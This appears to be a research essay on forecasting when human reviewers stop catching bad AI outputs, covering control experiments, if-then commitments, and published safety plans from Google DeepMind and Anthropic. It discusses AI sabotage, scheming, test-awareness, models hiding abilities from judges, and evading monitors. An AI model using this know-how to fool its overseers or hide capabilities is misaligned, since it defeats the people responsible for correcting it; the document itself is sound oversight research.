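$\Delta_g$ is the gap in general capability between the first Guard and the strongest Houdini, and $\Delta_d$ is the gap between their scores in the game. With $\Delta_g = 500$ and $\Delta_d = 300$, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. Adding one intermediate model raises this to 18%, but adding two gives only 16%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If $\Delta_d$ is zero, three steps raise the chance from 50% to 66%. Small steps therefore help much more when overseers start with an advantage, and they can't make a plan work if people are already bad judges of the first model.

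There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to people. The Guards were all language models from early 2025 or before, and the Houdinis had been told to deceive and had not learned to do it in training. Much of the sabotage would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, the Houdini only had to describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out, and another AI model decided whether it had worked.

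Unlike the Guards, people also don't get more capable with each generation of AI, so the Guard's improvement in Debate is no evidence that human judges will keep up. For people, the Houdini's line matters more, and it was nearly flat in Debate and Wargames but steep in Backdoor Code.

A developer could make the method more useful by having its own reviewers play the Guard against several models, which would place them on the same scale. The developer could then fit the curve to older models and check whether it predicts how the reviewers do against a newer one. If that prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the curve for the next model.

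### Scoring dated forecasts

Experts may know things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a planned change in training, but their forecasts are useful only if someone can later check them. Hubinger came close to this in 2025, when he revisited probabilities he had given in early 2024. He had put a 5–10% chance on text-prediction training by itself becoming a catastrophic source of misalignment, and he lowered it to 1–5%. He had given 20–25% to misalignment from training on long real-world tasks, and thought developers had hardly begun that kind of training. Revising estimates in public is good practice, but nobody can score these estimates because they have no date and no test for what counts as catastrophic.

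Experts can also be too pessimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says he grew nervous about misbehaving models earlier in 2025 and wrote an internal memo about it that "didn't age well".

A forecast about the limit should include everything needed to settle it. For example, a developer might assign a 70% probability to the claim that, by 1 December 2027, specialists with an hour per code change will approve more than 40% of the bad changes written by its strongest model. The developer also has to commit to running the test on that date.

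A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the developer should ask for forecasts about many kinds of task. But if AI advances faster than everyone expected, all the forecasts may be wrong at once. If the developer asked separately when a model will reach a particular capability score and what will happen once it does, the results would show which part the experts got wrong.

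The straight-line forecast is a good baseline. Experts who can't beat it over several model generations aren't adding much, however good their reasons sound. A developer should also include forecasters from outside the company, because its own staff may have an interest in predicting that the limit will come late.

### What can mislead all three methods

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it makes simple mistakes in tests and subtler ones in ordinary work, the measured $f$ will be too low. If newer models recognise tests more often, the measured trend will also be too flat. These measurements will mislead experts who rely on them and anyone who uses them to score the forecasts.

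Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested had only a minor effect on Anthropic's measurements of misbehaviour in 2025. The company removed one training dataset after finding that it had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The finished model was less aware of tests and also misbehaved less. This is reassuring about one company's models in late 2025, but it is weak evidence about later ones. Hubinger recommends testing models on records of real use inside AI companies, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary work. He expects models will eventually recognise those tests too, because past records always differ somewhat from new ones.

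Reference answers can also become unavailable. Leike wanted real tasks that were too hard for people to judge directly but had known answers. He pointed out that these requirements conflict, since people who can't judge a real task usually don't know the answer. Planting errors in the work gets around this, but an audience member noted that evaluators, or the AI helping them, might recognise that the work had been altered but not understand what was wrong with it.

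Losing the hardest reference answers can make a worsening trend look like an improvement. Suppose the fifth model in the invented series has an $f$ of 0.35 on the easier 60% of bad outputs and 0.75 on the rest, or 0.51 overall. If the developer has reference answers only for the easier ones, it will measure 0.35, down from the fourth model's 0.37, and the problem would appear to have stopped growing. The developer should report what share of outputs has no reference answer and keep a fixed set of easier and harder tasks for comparison.

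Evaluators may give no warning that they are reaching the limit. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after doing research, so a survey of their confidence could have shown improvement while they were being misled.

### What a judge can't certify

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical reason why evaluators can't find their own limit. The theory describes a judge by a partition, which sorts outputs into groups that the judge can't tell apart. The judge therefore has to give all the outputs in a group the same verdict.

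In Mahran's example, a solution to a mathematics problem has either valid or flawed reasoning, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only final answers sorts the solutions into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution.

Suppose this judge tests what a model can perceive by sending it each solution and asking for a reply that looks the same. A model that misreads 8 as 3 has to give the same reply to both digits, so the judge will see a mismatch and know that the model misses a distinction. But a model that reads the reasoning can give exactly the same replies as one that reads only the final answer, so the judge can't tell which of them wrote the replies.

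So a judge can confirm that a difference exists but can't rule one out. A model that passes the test perceives at least as much as the judge, but the test can never show that it perceives no more. Mahran first reached an informal version of this conclusion in 2012. Its main consequence for AI safety is that behavioural tests alone can't prove that a model lacks an ability unless the developer assumes the model is cooperating.

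The same reasoning gives an upper bound on how good evaluators can be. Suppose a share $u$ of bad outputs look exactly like good ones, so that evaluators approve them at the same rate, $s$. Then $f$ is at least $us$, and

$$s - f \le s(1-u)$$

With $s$ at 0.9 and a standard of 0.5, evaluation must fail once $u$ exceeds 44%. Paying the same evaluators more won't help if they can't tell the bad outputs from the good ones. They also can't estimate $u$ by thinking about their own performance, because a bad output they can't recognise looks good to them.

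Despite Mahran's result, a developer can still measure the limit by planting known errors and counting how often evaluators miss them. The result applies most strongly where nobody knows the right answer, as with overall safety assessments. It gives no rate of change, so a developer can't use it to predict which model generation will pass the limit.

The theory also idealises judges by treating two outputs as either distinguishable or not, while a real reviewer might notice a difference on some days and not on others. A reviewer with more time or a better tool counts as a different judge, who may see more. The theory shows only that a more perceptive model could imitate a less perceptive one. To do this, the model would have to know how the judge perceives outputs and choose to hide what it sees. Mahran cites experiments in which adding random noise to models that were deliberately doing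 badly often raised the models' scores. The theory's result doesn't apply to this method because adding noise changes the model instead of just observing it.

Developers are most likely to encounter this problem when they compare a new model with one they already trust. If reviewers see no difference between the two models' work, the new model may be just as safe, or it may have problems they can't see. Adding reviewers helps only if the new ones can tell apart outputs that the first group can't. In Mahran's example, ten more people who read only final answers wouldn't help, but one person who reads the reasoning would distinguish every valid solution from its flawed counterpart.

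## Writing the limit into a safety plan

A developer that has forecast when its evaluators will fail must also decide how to respond. AI companies already use if-then commitments for such decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, and the "then" is a set of precautions that must be in place once a model has it. If the precautions aren't ready, the developer delays the model. He suggests leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests show a model is near the tripwire. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to do little more than run the tests.

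An if-then commitment for human evaluation sets a limit on the measured share of bad outputs that evaluators approve. Once they exceed it, the developer must stop relying on their approval. Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many small incidents, where noticing problems and reacting may work better. Most wrong approvals are small incidents, but they often go unnoticed, and a developer can't react to errors it doesn't notice.

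### A complete statement

The table gives an invented statement for a company whose AI agents run machine learning experiments. An agent writes the code, trains a small model, analyses the results and reports a conclusion, which a reviewer approves or rejects before anyone relies on it. An experiment counts as flawed if correcting its mistakes would change the conclusion. The company is at the first generation of the invented series in which $f$ rises from 0.10 to a forecast 0.51. It estimated the trend by testing its reviewers on older models' work.

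| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task class | Experiments that an AI agent designs, runs and analyses, and whose conclusions affect how the company trains its next model |
| Evaluator and time allowed | One research engineer who still runs experiments, with two hours, all code, data and logs, and version 3 of the company's AI critic, which points out possible flaws but gives no verdict |
| Measure and standard | Reviewers approve at most 50% of flawed experiments and at least 80% of sound ones. The company expects them to miss this standard with the fifth model generation |
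| Test schedule | Every three months, and always before anyone relies on a new model's experiments. Each test has 200 flawed experiments (40 with natural flaws, 160 with planted ones) and 160 sound ones. An outside tester fixes the reference answers before it starts |
| Trigger | Reviewers approve 24 or more of the 200 flawed experiments, or 10 or more of the 40 with natural flaws |
| Response | The company starts building a replacement for this kind of review, to be ready within two generations. If reviewers approve 87 or more of the 200 before the replacement has passed the same test, the company stops training on their approvals and uses only conclusions that a separate team has reproduced with its own code |
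| Person who decides | The head of safety, who doesn't manage the research team, has ten days to declare the trigger. The outside tester publishes the counts either way |
| Rule for revision | The company can tighten the statement at any time. To loosen it, the board must publish its reasons and wait six months, and it can't do this between a trigger and the replacement's first successful test |

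The table includes a row on the evaluator because plans often leave it out. A Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that the company's models were unable to scheme, assumed that AI systems working inside the company would get at least as much oversight as its human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that the safety case described this oversight only abstractly and never demonstrated its strength. It also said that review capacity was unlikely to keep up with the volume of AI output, and that people would check AI systems less as they came to trust them. If a company's plan records that reviewers take two hours, the company can later check whether they still do.

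A company does have to check whether its oversight is working, though. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because a company may have the staff and tools to check its AI systems and still not use them. They propose 14 measures for companies that automate their own research, including how researchers spend their time and the share of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each received. They expect the defect measure to take the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight, and they note that nobody knows how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

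The invented standard has two halves because reviewers who rejected everything would have an $f$ of zero and so would pass a limit on $f$ alone. With $s$ at 0.9, an $f$ of 0.50 gives an $s-f$ of 0.4, which is looser than the 0.5 in earlier examples. The company might accept this for experiments because later experiments will expose some of the mistakes. It should set a much stricter standard for decisions that won't be checked again before a mistake could cause harm.

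To build the test, specialists spend a full day checking each of 200 ordinary experiments. If one in five is flawed, they find 40 experiments with natural flaws and 160 sound ones. The outside tester then plants a flaw in a copy of each sound experiment, and no reviewer sees both versions. The company mixes the test items into reviewers' normal work so that flaws stay fairly rare, and removes the items before anyone uses their conclusions.

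This test takes so many resources that the company also needs a quicker one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, and designing quicker tests around it. A model that fails an easy test would almost certainly fail the hard one, so the developer can stop there. For reviewers, the reassuring result is a pass, so the quicker test has to be harder than their normal work. Each month, the company could give them 30 flawed experiments and one hour for each instead of two. If they reject all 30, their $f$ is probably below 10% even under those conditions.

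Karnofsky also explains that vague wording such as "significantly enabling a non-expert" survives because it causes no trouble while models fail easy tests. At that stage, they are far from the tripwire on almost any reading. Once they pass the tests, the company has a lot of room to decide what the wording meant. "Meaningful human oversight" in a safety plan has the same weakness.

### Why the trigger is far below the standard

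If the forecast trend holds, reviewers will narrowly miss the standard in the fifth generation. Suppose a replacement for human review takes two generations to build and test. If the company starts when $f$ reaches 0.25, in the third generation, the replacement will be ready in the fifth, which leaves no margin. If the company starts when $f$ reaches 0.16, in the second generation, the replacement will be ready by the fourth, one generation before reviewers miss the standard.

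The same calculation works for other trends and lead times:

$$\ln\frac{f_T}{1-f_T} = \ln\frac{f_L}{1-f_L} - b(k+m)$$

Here $f_T$ is the trigger, $f_L$ is the highest $f$ the standard allows, $b$ is the rise in the log-odds of $f$ per generation, $k$ is the number of generations a replacement takes, and $m$ is the number of extra generations kept as a margin. At $f_L = 0.50$, the first term on the right is zero. With $b = 0.555$, $k = 2$ and $m = 1$, the right-hand side is −1.665, which gives $f_T = 0.16$. With $m = 0$, it is −1.11, which gives $f_T = 0.25$.

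One spare generation is enough if the replacement takes three generations instead of two, or if the log-odds rise 50% faster than expected, but not if both happen. A sudden jump could also use up nearly all of the spare generation. If the log-odds jumped by 0.99, as Wen and colleagues found after RLHF, and then rose by the ordinary amount, $f$ would go from 0.16 to 0.47 in two generations.

The company should also convert the lead time into months. If it releases a new generation every six months, a replacement that takes a year is two generations away. If it speeds up to one every four months, the same replacement is three generations away and the margin is gone, even though the reviewers and engineers are on schedule.

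The trigger of 24 approvals allows for sampling error. A measured $f$ of 0.16 would mean 32 approvals out of 200, but if the company waited for 32, it would miss a true rate of 0.16 nearly half the time. At 24 approvals the measured rate is 0.12, and the upper end of its 95% interval is just above 0.16. With this rule, the company acts about 95% of the time when the true rate is 0.16. It also gets a false alarm in about one test in five when the true rate is still 0.10, which seems acceptable because a false alarm only means starting on the replacement a generation early. The same rule applied to the standard of 0.50 gives the figure of 87 approvals.

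A company that writes its first statement at the fourth generation, with $f$ already at 0.37, has missed both triggers. Its reviewers will probably fail one generation before any replacement can be ready, so it needs a plan for that gap from the start.

### Why decide in advance

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the best evidence that oversight can get worse without anyone noticing. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which current methods of auditing and monitoring AI systems could deteriorate. For example, today's models often write out their reasoning in text that people can read. If new designs moved that reasoning into a model's internal state, anyone who relied on the text could no longer read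 it. The experts disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the report, says existing oversight methods mostly work well on today's systems. But developers don't routinely track many of the properties that make these methods work, so "some loss of oversight could go unnoticed". The report recommends that risk assessments forecast whether those properties will last, so that, in the words of Taylor's summary, safety arguments "do not silently expire".

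*Loss of Oversight* is mostly about catching bad behaviour, often with one AI model monitoring another. It doesn't measure how often human reviewers approve bad work, but the same thing could easily happen to them. The invented company's reviewers read the agent's logs. If the next agent's logs contained no reasoning, $f$ could jump even if the reviewers, the critic and the two hours stayed the same. The company should treat a change in what reviewers can see as a new evaluator and repeat the test.

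Seven months later, UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening in tests of new models, "some faster than we anticipated". The spare generation is worth keeping because even people who had just studied the decline underestimated its speed in some cases.

Preparation also takes longer than the technical work alone. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, whose safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to making its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for certain dangerous uses. Researchers built classifiers that block such conversations. Other staff then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have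 an exemption, and make sure partners serving the models ran the classifiers too. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have achieved this without a public goal, though he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. He helped run the policy, so he isn't neutral. But a replacement for human review would need the same kind of cooperation, including from researchers who may prefer the quicker approvals they get now.

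Writing the standard down early also makes it harder to move. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments someone might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to be aligned. According to the post, models have now done or nearly done everything on the list. This is weak evidence that unwritten standards move, because anyone choosing old thresholds with hindsight can pick ones that models have passed. But a company with no written standard could easily shift its limit. If its reviewers approved 55% of flawed experiments just before a major training run, someone would find a reason to set the limit at 60%.

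### Choosing a response the company will carry out

If human review stops working before its replacement is ready, the easiest response is to stop training on reviewers' ratings, so the model no longer learns to exploit what they overlook. But this doesn't undo earlier training, and staff would still act on the flawed conclusions that reviewers approve.

A company can also deal with that problem by restricting the model to work that someone can check in another way. The invented company would use only conclusions that a separate team had reproduced. Reproducing the conclusions would slow its research considerably and would still miss any mistaken assumption that both teams shared.

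The company can also change the oversight method, for example by giving reviewers more time or a better critic. The new method must first pass the same known-answer test, because its $f$ is unknown until then. Some changes only delay the limit. Suppose eight-hour reviews lower the log-odds of $f$ by 1, which would cut the fourth generation's rate from 0.37 to 0.18. With the log-odds rising by 0.555 per generation, the improvement would be gone in less than two generations. UK AISI considers the emerging methods for monitoring AI systems too immature to make up for what current ones may lose.

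Holding back the next model is the most drastic option. For AI-run experiments, it would have to cover use inside the company, where the experiments take place, because they would continue if only the public release were delayed. Outsiders also have the least reason to believe a promise to hold back a model. Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A company that knows it won't hold back a model should promise the less drastic responses and keep that promise.

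### Precision, gaming and the number of tasks

One objection is that a figure such as 0.16 gives a false impression of precision, which is a reason to write the statement differently. Uncertainty about a risk can last for months. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone".

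A trigger settles what the company will do while it is unsure. In the invented statement, the company starts work on a replacement unless the test shows that $f$ is probably below 0.16. This doesn't imply that reviewers are fine at 0.15 and useless at 0.17. In his 2024 paper on tripwires, Karnofsky also points out that companies weren't waiting for thorough analysis before building more powerful models, so they shouldn't wait for it before committing to precautions.

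The objection holds where nobody has reference answers, as with overall safety assessments, because any figure for $f$ would be a guess. The developer should write "untested" in that row and say what evidence it will require besides its reviewers' approval.

Another objection is that the company will train towards the test. Reviewers may learn what planted flaws look like, and managers may prefer flaws that are easy to find. Karnofsky saw a related risk in safety policies generally, that people who find a requirement unreasonable may try to satisfy its letter and not its spirit. Fresh test items and an outside tester help, but the best protection is to count natural flaws separately. Suppose reviewers approve only 5% of planted flaws but still approve 30% of natural ones. They would approve 8 planted and 12 natural flaws. The total of 20 is below the first trigger, but the 12 natural flaws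 are above the second. If $f$ for natural flaws is 0.30, the second trigger catches it about 80% of the time.

The number of task classes is a more practical problem. In the invented example, one test takes 1,600 hours of specialist checking and 720 hours of review. Running four tests a year would take about five full-time people for each task class. Ten classes would need about 50 people, which a large AI company could afford, but 200 classes would need about a thousand.

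Karnofsky kept his list of tripwires short by leaving out a capability when another would give early warning of it. He also left out dangers that a company could remove quickly and cheaply, since those need no advance commitment. By the same reasoning, a developer could restrict its statements to tasks where a wrong approval could do serious harm, a replacement for human evaluation would take long to build, and the limit may be near. One hard task can stand in for several easier ones, provided the developer occasionally tests an easier one to confirm that its reviewers do better there. The plan also needs a default for everything else, such as a rule that nobody may use human approval of outputs on an untested task as the main evidence for releasing a model.

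### Promises that companies withdraw

The objection that a company can withdraw its commitment is more serious, because Anthropic has done so. It had given the impression that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low, and it dropped that commitment in February 2026. A reader who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

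Karnofsky, who led the revision, answers that a rigid promise can tie a company to actions that no longer reduce risk. He also says he felt enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But they note that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and that the reports it now publishes instead rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

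The invented company would face the same pressure over which experiments count as flawed. Suppose reviewers approve 26 of the 200. If a manager can argue afterwards that three of those were sound, the count falls to 23, which is too low to trigger any action. To prevent this, the outside tester finalizes the reference answers before the test starts and publishes the counts whatever the head of safety decides.

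The company can also separate testing its reviewers from responding to the results. In his 2024 paper for Carnegie, Karnofsky allowed for escape clauses, which let a developer drop its commitments if a competitor without such limits is close to building more capable models. A competitor's progress might be a reason to continue risky research, but it doesn't make reviewers better at finding flaws. The plan could therefore let an escape clause suspend the company's response, while always requiring the company to run the tests and publish them.

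If the company can also cancel the tests, or move the trigger after seeing the result, the objection is correct and the statement does not bind the company. It is then only a public forecast, though outsiders could still ask why the company stopped testing just before the generation in which it expected its reviewers to fail.

### Plans that claim not to need human judgment

Most safety plans that use programs and AI monitors to check outputs still depend on human judgment, because somebody has to decide whether the monitor is good enough, usually by comparing its results with people's judgments. In these plans, the developer should state how well its staff can judge a monitor, and at what point it expects them to stop being able to. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also warned of a circular dependence if AI systems help to write the monitors and logging systems that later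 oversee AI.

Chan and colleagues suggest a test that could supply the reference answers. A company instructs an AI agent to sabotage experiments in an isolated copy of the company's research system, then counts how often its normal oversight catches the sabotage. The company knows that sabotage took place because it gave the instruction. A model acting without such instructions might behave quite differently, so a high detection rate shows only that the oversight works against the kinds of sabotage the company thought of.

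The claim can also be true for a particular task, such as accepting machine-checked proofs of short theorems. The company then has no limit to forecast for that task, but it would need a statement again once its agents' theorems relied on long new definitions.

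## What published safety plans say about the limit

AI companies have published plans that partly overlap with the invented statement. The table compares two of them. One is the April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues on Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from AI. The other is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Question | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
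|---|---|---|
| Do the authors expect a limit? | Yes. Outputs become hard to judge once a model is more capable than its overseers | Partly. Safety evidence may be suspect once AI produces much of it |
| On which tasks? | Examples include a very long contract and hard science questions | AI research and the assessment of a model's risks |
| At what level? | "beyond that of its overseers" | AI that could replace the company's researchers, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress |
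| How would they test for it? | Experiments with people judging AI debates | Tests of what models can do and how they behave |
| What would they do? | Give people AI help, and use AI judges and monitors | Demand stronger evidence, have AI analyse the company's logs and get an outside review |

Both companies have much more to say about measuring the AI system than about measuring the people who check it.

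### Google DeepMind expects people to need AI help

Shah and colleagues see no reason why AI should stop at human level. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseers widens, and overseers may struggle to distinguish a more capable model's good outputs from its bad ones. They therefore don't plan to rely on people alone to supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

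Sometimes a person can't understand why an output is good, as may happen with a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In other cases, the main difficulty is time. Expert lawyers could understand a contract of several thousand pages but would need a very long time to check it, and a second AI could help by pointing to a few suspicious lines. By Shah and colleagues' account, some evaluators were already near the limit in April 2025. They thought that models' answers to hard science questions had recently become difficult to understand for people short of time, and sometimes for experts.

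Shah and colleagues write that it is "not possible to pinpoint a particular capability level" at which the risks they discuss will appear, because different harms require different abilities. Their remark is about when dangers arise, but the same reasoning applies to human reviewers, who will fail at different points on different tasks. This is a reason to state a capability level for each task. They imagine a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. People might be unable to find a security flaw hidden by such a system and still have no trouble evaluating its machine-checked proofs.

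OpenAI's 2023 warning was no more specific. But Google DeepMind's method for misuse uses test scores and forecasts, and a developer could apply the same method to its own reviewers, with the false approval rate $f$ as the score.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities won't make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they are right, a developer should see $f$ rising before it reaches the limit. But they don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, several model generations could arrive in the year it takes to build a replacement for human review.

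### Debate needs a good enough judge

Shah and colleagues define the goal of amplified oversight as feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think. They planned to focus on debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person decides which one is right.

Debate helps only if the judge is good enough to begin with. Shah and colleagues take this idea from work published in 2019, and they call for experiments to find out whether people meet that minimum. They are close to asking for a measured limit, though for a person who has AI help.

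The results they review are mixed. In several studies, the judge answered questions about a text while seeing only short quotations from it. Two studies with human debaters found no significant gain in accuracy. A later one found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 in their place. Training AI debaters raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 4%. When people with no coding experience judged AI debates about code, the results were mostly negative.

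Hiding the text gives the debaters an advantage but doesn't weaken the judge's ability to reason. A future model may know more than its judge, reason better, and be more persuasive. These experiments could therefore make debate look more useful than it will be.

A dishonest debater can also build an argument with many steps, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which one. If the argument has 200 steps and the honest debater can only guess, it has a 1 in 200 chance of pointing to the false one. When it guesses wrong, the judge sees a long argument with no identified flaw. Researchers are looking for debate rules that prevent this.

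Some good decisions may have no short explanation, because the model learned them from patterns across a huge amount of data. Shah and colleagues want oversight to take these patterns into account, but a debate can't easily present them. A developer that plans to use debate when human evaluation stops working should therefore also state in advance when people will no longer be able to judge the debates.

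### A safety case that relies on human oversight

Google DeepMind came closer to naming a level in 2025, when it argued in a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and have basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. Under this argument, a model can't do severe harm by scheming if tests show that it lacks either ability.

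The stealth requirement depends on human oversight. In the reviewers' account, Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees to succeed. This implies that people will catch sabotage inside the company until a model is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, which amounts to stating the limit for that one task.

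The six reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the work, objected that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". Google DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument. The argument relied on the assumptions that oversight of employees prevents severe harm, that AI will get at least as much oversight, and that AI is similar enough to people for the comparison to work.

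They offered two counterexamples to the first assumption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both changes got past the companies' controls without exceptional stealth.

These cases weaken the assumption, but less than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, and a saboteur usually needs a particular result, which may be harder to disguise. Knight Capital's loss was also below $1 billion, the reviewers' monetary threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update met that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. That one case shows that ordinary review can miss a disastrous change, but not how often it does.

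Google DeepMind had listed several of the other problems itself. People might trust an AI more than a colleague, or weaken oversight of it to save money. An AI might act faster than people can follow or write code that they don't understand. The company judged that its argument would still hold for the near future. The reviewers replied that the company hadn't measured these risks or explained why they were acceptable. They gave the company a chance to comment on a draft of their review.

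Most of the tests in the safety case measured the model. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the tested abilities on those tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task.

In one stealth test that did measure people, models tried to influence human decisions without being caught and, according to the reviewers, succeeded 35–56% of the time. If a developer counted each success as a wrong approval, a 56% rate would fail even the invented company's loose standard of 50%. The reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth, but persuasion matters just as much for a statement about human judgment.

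The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its dangerous capability levels, and it assumes that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. A statement of when human evaluation will stop working needs this kind of trigger. But the safety case depends on models lacking certain abilities, and the company is working to improve some of them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. Shah and colleagues had expected that arguments based on a model's inability would soon stop working.

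### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. One threshold, for AI that automates AI research, does contain numbers. It is the closest thing in the policy to a limit of human evaluation.

A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The company would also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seemed likely to accelerate even more.

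Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms each make AI training three times as effective, or 9 times together. Gains multiply from year to year, so two years' progress makes training $9 \times 9 = 81$ times as effective. The new pace must be double both the rate the company would expect without much AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

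Anthropic thinks that beyond this threshold, AI might do much of the research behind risk assessments and also be very good at deception. It recommends that developers then examine whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic can't promise to follow it alone.

The recommendation is valuable, but it is about deliberate manipulation. In the scenario Bowkis and colleagues describe, the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, and people approve a wrong assessment because they can't see its flaws. A search for manipulation could correctly find none even though the assessment is wrong.

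The threshold is also a poor measure of when reviewers will fail. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if progress stayed at its usual pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose agents run five times as many experiments, but a chip shortage keeps overall progress at its usual pace. The threshold would not be crossed, but reviewers who used to have two hours for each experiment would have 24 minutes. The threshold may still be a reasonable way to detect runaway progress, which is the company's aim, but it would give no warning that reviewers were failing.

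The policy has another threshold that a model would probably reach earlier. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by altering the evidence about their own safety. A developer should then make a strong argument that the systems won't do this. Part of the argument may be that the systems can't commit sabotage unnoticed, which depends on how well people and monitors can detect it.

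In explaining why it prioritizes one threat from AI, Anthropic says it considers the harm "highly plausible" if AI models, like senior technical staff, routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. A company could reach that point without changing its model if people checked less of the model's work. Its safety plan would need to define "very little", perhaps by setting a minimum share of consequential steps that a person must read.

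### What happened as models approached the threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to weakening human judgment, because it came before anyone had settled whether the model had crossed the threshold.

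Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI help had made Anthropic's research significantly faster by August, though the company did not believe the pace had doubled. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

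The evaluation group METR later checked the research part of that assessment, with access to a private version and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date it covers, and models' time horizons now double in about that time. Since even a well-informed outside group could say only that a crossing was plausible, a plan needs a rule for what to do until the answer is clear.

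Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that the company's models are safe enough. One of its main claims is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that this claim could be wrong, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. Such a review may find real problems, but a developer would have to know how often Claude misses them before treating its approval as independent evidence.

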